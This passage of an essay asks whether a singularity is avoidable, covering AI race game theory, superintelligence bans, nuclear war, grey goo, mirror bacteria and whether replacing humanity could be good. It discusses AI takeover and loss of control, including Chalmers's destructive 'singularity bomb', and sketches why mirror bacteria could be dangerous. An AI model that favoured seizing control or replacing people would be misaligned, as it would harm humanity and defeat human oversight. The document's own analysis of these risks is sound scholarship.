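An assurance game does not guarantee that either side will pause. In the second table, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. If the chance of ruin is 12%, just past the dividing line, that threshold rises to about 81%. When the danger is smaller, each side has to be more certain that the other will pause, so an agreement needs more inspection.

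*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race to develop AI and when they would pause. In the model, a state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technological uncertainty, both race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between these thresholds, a pause is stable only if each state trusts the other. If one state is well ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the other sees a chance to overtake. An experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this.

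Roussel and colleagues infer from expert statements, polls and new safety institutes that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence dates mainly from 2023 to 2025 and shows concern more clearly than any willingness to stop. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban.

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has more than two competitors. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest skill after subtracting them wins. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions alone. The table shows that chance, calculated from the paper's formulas. It assumes that each team considers a rival's success as bad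 as a disaster, and that teams can differ in skill by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams makes disaster more likely because each team has less to lose by skimping on safety. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning will probably lose, so its carelessness is unlikely to matter, but a little carelessness still improves its odds. Knowledge of rivals' progress is also dangerous, because a leading team can see when a rival is close behind and how many precautions it must drop to stay ahead. However, if teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams then take big risks, and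 the best of many teams is rarely weak. Reducing hostility between teams always helps.

Secrecy can also make restraint harder. It makes restraint easier in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams there choose once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes another problem with poor monitoring. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if and only if the other does, but neither can reliably see whether the other has stopped, and the race becomes a war of attrition. Inspectors could help end a race by showing who has stopped, but they would find it hard to learn this without also learning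 something about who is ahead, which can start a race.

These models also reveal less about avoiding a singularity than their discussion of pausing suggests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always builds the machine. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a state that pauses can still win, only more safely. The stable outcome they find is careful building. Only the August post includes an outcome in which nobody builds. If safety research cut the chance of ruin from 20% to 5%, the second table would turn back into the first, and a pause based on fear would lose its support while a 5% chance of ruin remained.

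### Technologies that people have left alone

The AI governance researcher Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back from or abandoned a technology, though many still need checking. History would contain few such cases if Vinge's reasoning held for every useful technology. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) notes that some of these technologies were strategically promising and that many people at the time thought them inevitable. The number of cases matters less than whether the pressures to develop those technologies resembled the pressures to develop AI.

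Biological weapons come closest in military importance. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that some of the strongest treaties and taboos cover them, and that no country openly has a programme. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and continued its programme in secret. The convention has no inspection system, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Germs were also unattractive as weapons because they are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that releases them, and governments that already had nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing them. Governments would be much more tempted to break a ban on superintelligence, and a single secret programme on the Soviet scale might be enough to defeat it.

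Vinge's first step fails for human cloning, because a country with cloned citizens has no advantage over its neighbours and few parents want the procedure. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then outlawed human cloning, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. The high rate of failed pregnancies and defects in cloned animals also gave doctors a reason to hold back, apart from ethics or treaties. Cloning shows that people can leave a feasible technology alone for decades, but only when hardly anyone stands to gain from it.

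Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit, offers somewhat more to gain, because parents might pay to protect their children from disease. It is also cheap and easy to hide. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, against a broad scientific consensus, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His announcement did not set off a rush to copy him, and the norm survived. It could survive because his breach changed the lives of a few children and left everyone else largely unaffected. If someone built an uncontrolled superintelligence, people would not have the chance to punish the offender and restore the rule.

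People sometimes hold back from developing a technology even when the rewards would be large. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, yet large countries have held back from it. But the benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the world, whereas the profits from a better AI model go to the company that sells it.

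Nuclear weapons are a mixed example and suggest that preventing innovation is easier than preventing old technology from spreading. Around ten countries have the bomb, far fewer than could build it, and AI Impacts counts only the United States and France as having developed it independently. India, Pakistan and North Korea are at roughly the level the superpowers had reached in the 1940s and 1950s. Nobody has set off a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and bans on testing probably helped. A treaty on superintelligence would likewise aim to keep the most advanced technology from advancing further, but a more capable AI model has many uses, whereas a bigger bomb had little military use.

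A ban on AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on germs or gene editing in one respect, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. These chips come from a handful of factories, and the data centres that house them draw enough electricity to be hard to hide. Some proposals for a ban would therefore cap the computation used to train a single neural network. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, which shows that governments can act on the supply, although it does so to stay ahead of China. But enforcement will get harder as better algorithms get the same results from fewer chips. A cap that catches every dangerous project today would have to be lowered year after year, until it covered computers that ordinary companies own.

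### Delay, lasting prevention and prevention for ever

"Avoiding" a singularity can mean delaying it for some years, preventing it for the foreseeable future, or preventing it forever. The historical cases are evidence about the first and, more weakly, the second, but no case could be evidence about the third.

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over time. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. It has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred years. If twenty countries or companies each have an independent 1% chance of breaking the ban every year, it has only a 13% chance of lasting a decade. A ban could last forever only if its yearly chance of failure kept falling towards zero, even as cheaper computing made failure more likely.

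So Vinge may be right that whatever can happen will happen, given unlimited time and a risk that never fades, but a singularity might still not happen in any century that matters to people now alive. A delay could be valuable if people used the time well. It could also become permanent for a reason unrelated to the ban, such as the collapse of the civilisation that imposed it.

### Calls for a ban, and their critics

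Most current proposals ask for less than permanent prevention. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such a prohibition might end in ten years or never, depending on the research.

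The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, it would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. On its own, an American law would be the kind of ban Vinge had in mind, because it would bind one competitor and leave the rest free. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Because the United States would stop first, it would have to trust China to follow, or at least accept the consequences if China did not.

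Critics doubt that any such deal would hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that feared superintelligence would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind permanently. He wrote that "breakout" would be too easy and an arms-control agreement extremely unstable. This objection is strong if a country could start in secret and gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, but much weaker if the work needs data centres that inspectors can find. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded to the 2025 statement by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage, but this does not weaken the case for a treaty.

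Other critics think there is nothing to ban because a singularity is impossible. A reply in the magazine Persuasion to Andrea Miotti, who had called there for a treaty banning superintelligence, makes this case partly on the ground that improvement levels off. It also argues that AI that could design a deadly virus might design a vaccine against it, so a law that stopped one could stop the other. The strength of this objection depends on where the law sets the limit. A ban on systems far beyond human ability would leave today's models available for vaccine research, but a ban that began much lower, to allow a safety margin, would give up more of these benefits.

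Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, has disputed the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence was "arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that in the same post he called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

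Wang rejects the industry's default path and any "handover" of society to AI, but he proposes no ban and does not offer to halt Meta's own work. Fithian complained that Wang neither said Meta would slow down or stop nor suggested that governments should step in. Wang did cite a months-long delay to Meta's Muse model, and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to develop AI that improves itself.

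### Whether the belief makes itself true

*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". The payoff tables show when this would be true of an AI race. At a 5% chance of ruin, the belief makes no difference, because each side races whatever it expects the other to do. At 20%, the belief can decide the outcome, because a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. A government that has heard for years that nobody can stop the race will put the chance below 44% and race. Its rival then sees it racing and takes this as proof that the race was inevitable.

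However, saying that the race is avoidable does not make it avoidable. A side that pauses because it wrongly believes its rival will too gets −26, the worst score in either table. To pause with confidence, each side needs evidence that the other has stopped, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments. Likewise, Zuckerberg's proposal would give other laboratories a reason to hold back only if they could check how Meta was using its chips.

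## Nuclear war and grey goo as other runaway outcomes

A disaster could stop people from building superintelligence even if no ban did. Chalmers gives two examples, a global war and a grey-goo accident with nanotechnology. Each would also be a singularity in the broad sense of a runaway change that feeds on itself, though neither would produce anything more intelligent than a person.

Some events would stop an intelligence explosion without being singularities in any sense. Prinz (2013), summarising Chalmers's argument, mentions natural disasters as defeaters. An asteroid strike could end AI research, but no technology would have caused it.

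"Nuclear singularity" and "grey-goo singularity" apply the broad sense of "singularity" and are not established terms. Popular writing tends to treat such disasters as results of a singularity. For example, *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists grey goo and home-made weapons of mass destruction among the ways a singularity might kill everyone. Chalmers similarly cannot rule out that artificial systems will themselves cause a war or a grey-goo accident. A war before human-level AI would prevent an intelligence explosion from starting, while a war caused by AI systems might stop an explosion after machines had overtaken people but before they became superintelligent.

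### Two kinds of chain reaction

The runaway process inside a nuclear bomb is simple. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. If two of them do so on average, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at each step. A step takes about ten billionths of a second, so eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second, and together they split about a kilogram of uranium. The last ten doublings release 99.9% of the energy. Then the reaction stops, because the heat has blown the uranium apart and most neutrons escape without hitting anything. (Physicists on the wartime bomb project also checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not.)

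Escalation between nuclear powers resembles a nuclear chain reaction, since each strike gives the other side a reason to strike back. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground also has a reason to launch them early. But people, unlike neutrons, can choose not to continue the reaction. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles, judged it to be false and reported a malfunction. How many further strikes each strike provokes depends on fear, orders and how long people have to think. If the average falls below one, the exchange dies out, as a chain reaction does in a lump of uranium that is too small.

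Escalation also uses up weapons without making new ones. A war today could use no more than the roughly 12,000 warheads that exist, which governments took decades to build. In an intelligence explosion or a grey goo outbreak, each step would produce more of what drives the next. The closest nuclear equivalent is the arms race before a war, in which each side builds more weapons because the other has.

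### Vinge's return to mutual assured destruction

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for a later talk, describes a future in which nobody ever learns to write software good enough for strong AI. Big automation projects fail, demand for better chips dries up, and the singularity still hasn't happened by 2040. Slower progress might give people time to absorb what they had already discovered. But Vinge thought that humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse, because war and environmental damage would still threaten it.

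Among the risks of war, Vinge most feared a return to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two powers can destroy the other even after being attacked. He thought people were right to be terrified of nuclear terrorism but had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990. Tens of thousands of weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. He considered a return to those conditions very plausible and, combined with environmental stress, "a very plausible civilization killer". He also saw a feedback loop in which MAD planners accept ever higher levels of damage and very clever people then work to make sure their weapons can exceed those levels. He could think of no other threat in which human genius was so explicitly aimed at human destruction.

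In the same notes, Vinge writes that he still regards the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". He is comparing it only with other outcomes that are not catastrophes, so someone who gave a 60% chance to catastrophe, 25% to a singularity and 15% to everything else could agree with him. Vinge gave no figures, so his remark does not show whether he thought a singularity more likely than a ruinous war. The software failure he imagined has not happened, but the danger of war did not depend on it.

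A war could end the prospect of a singularity or only postpone it, depending on what happens afterwards. Chalmers allows for both, writing that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously and that a global war might stop progress entirely. In Vinge's "Wheel of Time" scenario, civilisation collapses and recovers again and again. He found this much more plausible than his optimistic scenario, a long and peaceful golden age. In a world like that, people might reach the threshold of machine intelligence several times. But Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, including how far civilisation would fall and how long recovery would take, except that the worst disaster could probably kill everyone. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, though he thought cheap access to space would itself come very close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

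### How bad a nuclear war would be

The worst estimates of the harm from nuclear war depend on nuclear winter, a theory that five American scientists put forward in 1983. In this theory, soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail far from the fighting. Vinge was sceptical of these claims, though he thought the effects of an all-out exchange were very uncertain.

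Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, had earlier simulated the fires from a regional war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet much. Robock and others objected that the simulation included too little fuel. The dispute is hard to settle because the cooling depends on several uncertain quantities: how many cities burn, how much fuel they contain, how high the smoke rises and how long it stays there. The number of deaths also depends on whether countries with food would keep exporting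 it.

A nuclear war could halt AI development even if the sceptics are right about the soot. The few factories that make advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a war could destroy the factories or cut them off from those suppliers. Stopping AI development permanently would be harder. Books, older computers and some trained engineers would probably survive anything short of extinction, so the survivors would know that AI was possible and roughly how to build it.

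### Drexler's replicator

Vinge also wondered how soon technology would give "irritable individuals", and not just states in a standoff, the power to kill everyone. Self-copying machines are the clearest example of such a technology, because a person would need to build and release only one.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Eric Drexler's 1986 estimate of how fast a replicator could copy itself. Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, with an arm to put molecules in place, a tape of instructions and a simple computer. He estimated that these parts would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

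Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. If only the original made copies, it would make 36. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles 36 times, and 2 to the power 36 is about 68.7 billion.

If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, all these machines together would weigh just over a milligram. They would reach a ton about eight hours later, still within Drexler's "less than a day". After about twelve more hours, they would outweigh every living thing on Earth if they had enough raw material. With growth this fast, people would have to detect the process early to have a chance of stopping it.

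Such arithmetic is not evidence that growth will continue. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, but they have not consumed the Earth in billions of years, because they run out of food or other organisms eat them.

### What would slow grey goo down

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tries to find out what would limit a replicator that ate living matter. He begins with a machine smaller and faster than Drexler's. It has 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. Unchecked, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours.

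Distance would be the first obstacle to grey goo, since machines drifting on the wind from a single release site would need about a month to cover the globe. That would seriously slow an accidental outbreak, but an attacker could cut the time to 40 minutes by releasing machines at a million evenly spaced sites.

A shortage of sulphur could also slow the machines down. The designs that Freitas considered are between 4% and 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, his sample of living matter, contains only 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, though a better design might need less of it. The machines might also run out of energy before they had used all the carbon, because diamond-like machines contain more chemical energy than the leaves and wood they would consume. They would already have destroyed plants and animals by then. Ordinary rock contains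 too little usable energy for the machines to consume the planet beneath the surface.

Freitas found that the strictest limit is heat. Building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly five times what burning a kilogram of wood releases. Rapid growth would therefore warm the planet, and above a certain temperature the heat would burn or boil the living matter the machines feed on. Machines that grew slowly enough to add only 4°C would take about 20 months to consume all of it, and Freitas thought even this much warming would reveal them. The table gives the time his figures imply for the last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the living matter.

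| Warming | At 100 MJ per kilogram | At 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column shows how much the reassuring result depends on the machines wasting energy. Drexler had calculated that a nearly perfect process might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the machines could work a thousand times as fast for the same warming. Freitas replied that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be wasteful.

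Freitas also considered a "grey dust" that would float in the air, build itself from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight. If it spread instantly, the descendants of one machine could blot out the sun in two days. Someone who noticed the sky had dimmed by 1% would have three and a half hours left. Such a short warning is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario early, although more sensitive dust detectors might give more time. But the dust would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought this would be very difficult, and the programmer Hal Finney doubted in a mailing-list post that it was possible, because most of the larger designs of the time also needed heavier atoms (Finney, 2000).

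### Why anyone would build it

Freitas thought it highly unlikely that machines able to consume the biosphere would arise purely by accident, because their designers would have to solve so many difficult problems. Drexler reached a similar view by considering what engineers would want to build. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that factories have no use for free-living replicators. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises the case that a desktop factory with nanoscale parts would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm, and no more mobile than a printer, so nobody would have an incentive to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator needs. By then grey goo had alarmed the public, and Drexler called it "an obsolete distraction".

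The argument works well against accidents. A malfunctioning printer does not start gathering its own raw materials, because it has no parts for doing so. The argument is weaker against malice, since someone who wants to destroy things has a reason to build a runaway replicator and a manufacturer does not. Drexler conceded that the laws of physics allow runaway replication, and thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a competitive world. Umbrello and Baum (2018) note that atomically precise manufacturing, which even the desktop factory would require, does not exist and may not be feasible.

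### Mirror life

This last doubt does not apply to a living replicator, because bacteria already copy themselves. The closest thing to grey goo that scientists now worry about is a bacterium built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Many molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

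In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism. Several of them had previously seen doing so as a long-term goal. Two of them said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for bans on research but support one here unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

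They argue that a mirror bacterium might escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains their reasoning. The viruses and predators that attack bacteria, and the immune systems of animals and plants, recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to recognise mirror images. Most antibiotics would have little or no effect for the same reason. Doctors could make mirror-image antibiotics, but these would work much less well without help from the patient's immune system. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause lethal infections in many species.

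A mirror bacterium would also have a handicap, because it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on. But it could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and at the normal rate, according to the technical report behind the warning (described in Felton, 2026, *Synthetically Made "Mirror Bacteria" Could Pose A Huge Risk To Multicellular Life*). A lack of predators might make up for scarce food, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The first mirror bacterium would probably be fragile, but scientists could then strengthen it with standard genetic techniques, according to a warning in the technical report quoted by The Debrief.

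Much of this remains extrapolation, because nobody can confirm that a mirror bacterium would outcompete natural ones, or infect many species, without making one. According to British science advisers cited by the Russian-language news site kz24.news, mirror molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Participants in a US National Academies workshop (2026) discussed slower damage, such as disruption to food webs and to the cycles that return nutrients to the soil and sea. This damage might take years to spread, so it would be irreversible but not very abrupt, and would fit the broad sense of "singularity" less well than Drexler's replicator does.

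The scientists who issued the warning expected that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, and two of them put the range at 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Research has since advanced on several fronts. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living chemicals, that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and it was not alive in the usual sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January that AI more capable than any then in existence could considerably shorten the time needed to build a mirror bacterium. If he is right, progress towards an AI singularity could also hasten one caused by mirror life.

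Governments have begun to act before anyone has created a mirror organism. In July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for creating one, though many such rules don't cover private funding and there is no binding global ban. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers start on treaties and laws now, because these take a long time, and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

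Deciding which mirror-biology research to restrict is hard because mirror molecules are useful on their own. They break down slowly in the body, which makes them promising as drugs. They also cannot reproduce, so the World Health Organization (2026) treats them as a much smaller concern than self-replicating mirror organisms. Some scientists would ban the mirror ribosome, the cellular machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. This ban would leave a safety margin, but it would also block an efficient way of making useful mirror proteins.

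### The singularity bomb

A mirror bacterium has no aims, and neither does grey goo unless someone builds it as a weapon. In a footnote to his discussion of how competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints, Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb" that would combine such destruction with an intelligence explosion. It is a machine more intelligent than any person, designed to value above all the destruction of the planet or of a particular population. Its secondary aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one succeeds.

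The superintelligent bomb would be a singularity in the core sense because it uses Good's mechanism, with each generation better than the last at finding ways to destroy its target. It also lacks some of the limits on other runaway processes. A nuclear chain reaction stops when the uranium blows itself apart, and bacteria cannot think of a way around a food shortage, but a superintelligent system that ran short of energy or chips could look for more. A state would have little reason to build a bomb that threatened the whole planet, because its makers might not survive. A version aimed at a particular population would be more tempting to someone who expected to be spared.

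Chalmers's example is a thought experiment, and it assumes that a machine could keep a destructive aim while its intelligence grew. But nothing in the mathematics of the intelligence explosion rules this out, since gains in intelligence would compound just as fast whether the machines were trying to cure diseases or to destroy the planet. Drexler had made the same point about replicators in the passage that gave grey goo its name, which Freitas quotes: they might be "superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable".

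## Why a possible singularity need not be a desirable one

Evidence that a singularity is likely, or hard to prevent, does not show that it would be good. People still infer that it would be good because it is likely, or that it is likely because it would be good, usually in one of three ways.

### Three bad inferences

Even if nobody can stop superintelligence, that is not a reason to welcome it, because an inevitable outcome can still be bad. Nor is an outcome good just because it is natural. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) described the creation of greater intelligence as a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. He also mentioned that the universe will become unliveable in a few hundred billion years if no intelligence intervenes. That end would be natural too, but nobody would call it good for that reason.

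Yudkowsky made a more careful argument from inevitability. He reasoned that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people could choose only which came first, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. If those are the only two possibilities, this is only a reason to prefer the superintelligence, and he acknowledged that the best available choice may still be a bad one.

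Wanting a singularity is not a reason to expect one. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he wanted his four grandparents to live until superintelligence arrived. Those are reasons to want a singularity soon, but they aren't evidence about when it will happen. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares Ray Kurzweil's ethical outlook but not his optimism about technology. Wanting something can make it more likely, because people fund what they want, but a forecast should then be based on the resulting money and work rather than on the desire itself.

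The argument that something cannot happen because it would be terrible has a bad record. In the 1890s the Polish banker Jan Bloch argued that modern firearms would turn a great European war into a ruinous deadlock, and that such a war had therefore become impossible except as a form of suicide. He was right about the deadlock, but the war still came in 1914. A terrible outcome can become less likely if people fear it enough to act. *David Brin's speculations about the future* suggests that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped to prevent the future it described by alarming millions of readers. But anyone who was sure that such a future was impossible would have had no reason to resist it.

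In the blog post *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity* (Brin, 2009), Brin also lists four possible outcomes for this century: self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and retreat, in which society turns away from such technology. He thinks a singularity is likely but not inevitable. The list is useful because a forecaster who uses it must give separate figures for good and bad singularities. The table shows two imaginary forecasters.

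| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | 10% | 10% |
| Positive singularity | 15% | 15% |
| Negative singularity | 45% | 5% |
| Retreat | 30% | 70% |

Suppose two people, A and B, assign the same probability to a positive singularity. A expects a singularity and dreads it, while B doubts that one will happen but would welcome it. A technical breakthrough that made a singularity more likely and retreat less likely would be bad news for A and good news for B. Their preferences also depend on the alternative, and even A might prefer a singularity with a one-in-four chance of going well to certain self-destruction.

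### How "singularitarian" joined the two claims

The word "singularitarian" originally meant someone who argued that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky's *Principles* redefined it as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. He also allowed for singularitarians who wanted only a particular kind of singularity, or who thought it merely better than the alternatives.

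Yudkowsky went much further. He wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that everyone could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

Mike Treder, a futurist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attacked the belief that the singularity is "possible and desirable". In *Singing the Singularity* (2009), he argued that people who admit they do not know what an event will be like cannot sensibly call it good. He also feared that anyone who expected a superintelligence to end poverty and war would neglect those problems in the meantime. Yet he thought it reasonable to expect some intelligence-driven break before 2100, and he wanted people to look for ways to influence it for the better.

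Some readers replied that Treder had taken his definition from a ten-year-old declaration that Yudkowsky no longer stood by. One pointed out that Treder accused the same people both of assuming a singularity would be good and of being arrogant enough to think careful management could make it good. These charges conflict, since careful management matters only if the outcome could be bad. But another reader answered that far more people had learned of the idea from Kurzweil's books than from Yudkowsky's circle, and that most of those fans just wanted it to happen. A third reader said they would press a button to bring about a singularity that was 75% likely to kill everyone, because life is already unbearable for so many people.

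In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky disowned an argument that had persuaded him in 1997. It held that either real moral value exists and a superintelligence would discover it, or nothing has value and a machine that killed everyone would destroy nothing of value. Building the machine therefore seemed either right or harmless. The argument leaves out the possibility that things matter because people and other creatures care about them. In that case there is a great deal to lose, and a machine with other goals would not necessarily protect any of it. The argument also assumes that a machine that discovers what is good will do it.

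In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates the break with his old view to when he fully understood what an optimization process is. Such a process pushes the world towards whatever ranks high by some criterion, and it can be very powerful whether or not the criterion is good. Natural selection, for example, has produced eyes and wings, but also parasites that eat their hosts alive.

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create a singularity as fast as possible, but he now wants to stop one. According to a wiki biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has called for a moratorium that governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expected superintelligence to be enormously powerful in both periods, so his view of its power cannot explain why he changed his mind.

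The meaning of "singularitarian" has also changed. The futurist David Wood still calls himself one, but he no longer means that a good outcome is assured. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses the term for people who think that human-level AI is possible, could arrive within decades and would be very hard to control, with results that might be dreadful or wonderful.

### Good for whom, and by what standard

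A singularity could be good in one sense and bad in another. Chalmers asks how good the resulting world would be for a particular person and the people they care about, and how good it would be, from a neutral standpoint, for such a world to exist. The two answers agree for some outcomes, such as an end to disease, which would be good, and the destruction of all sentient life, which would be bad.

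Chalmers thinks the replacement of humanity by nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad for us, but he sees a case for calling it good from a neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Aaronson partly agrees. He writes that if machines pressed for their rights with originality, humour and wit, people would have to grant them, and that if those machines then made humans obsolete, he would salute the new overlords. His welcome does not obviously extend to machines that kill people, since humans could become obsolete and still survive.

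The case for replacement assumes that the successors would be conscious. Chalmers thinks nonbiological systems can be conscious, but nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness. If he is wrong, replacement would leave a world of clever machines where nobody experiences anything. The case also assumes that creating better lives can make up for ending existing ones. Someone could be glad that superior beings existed elsewhere and still think it wrong to kill anyone to make room for them.

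Survival alone might not satisfy people either. Chalmers expects that many would dislike living apart from superintelligent systems, cut off from progress elsewhere. Living among them as inferiors could make human lives much less significant, even if the machines valued human happiness above everything. He would prefer people to become superintelligent themselves, perhaps by moving their minds to computers, though this raises the question of whether the person in the computer would be the same person.

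The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to state a neutral standard outright. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, began with happiness and added to it, because each simple standard had a consequence that he disliked. ("Transcension" is his term for a fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, at any speed.)

| Standard | Awkward consequence |
|---|---|
| Happiness alone | The universe could become a single wave of pleasure, with no thought or life as people know it |
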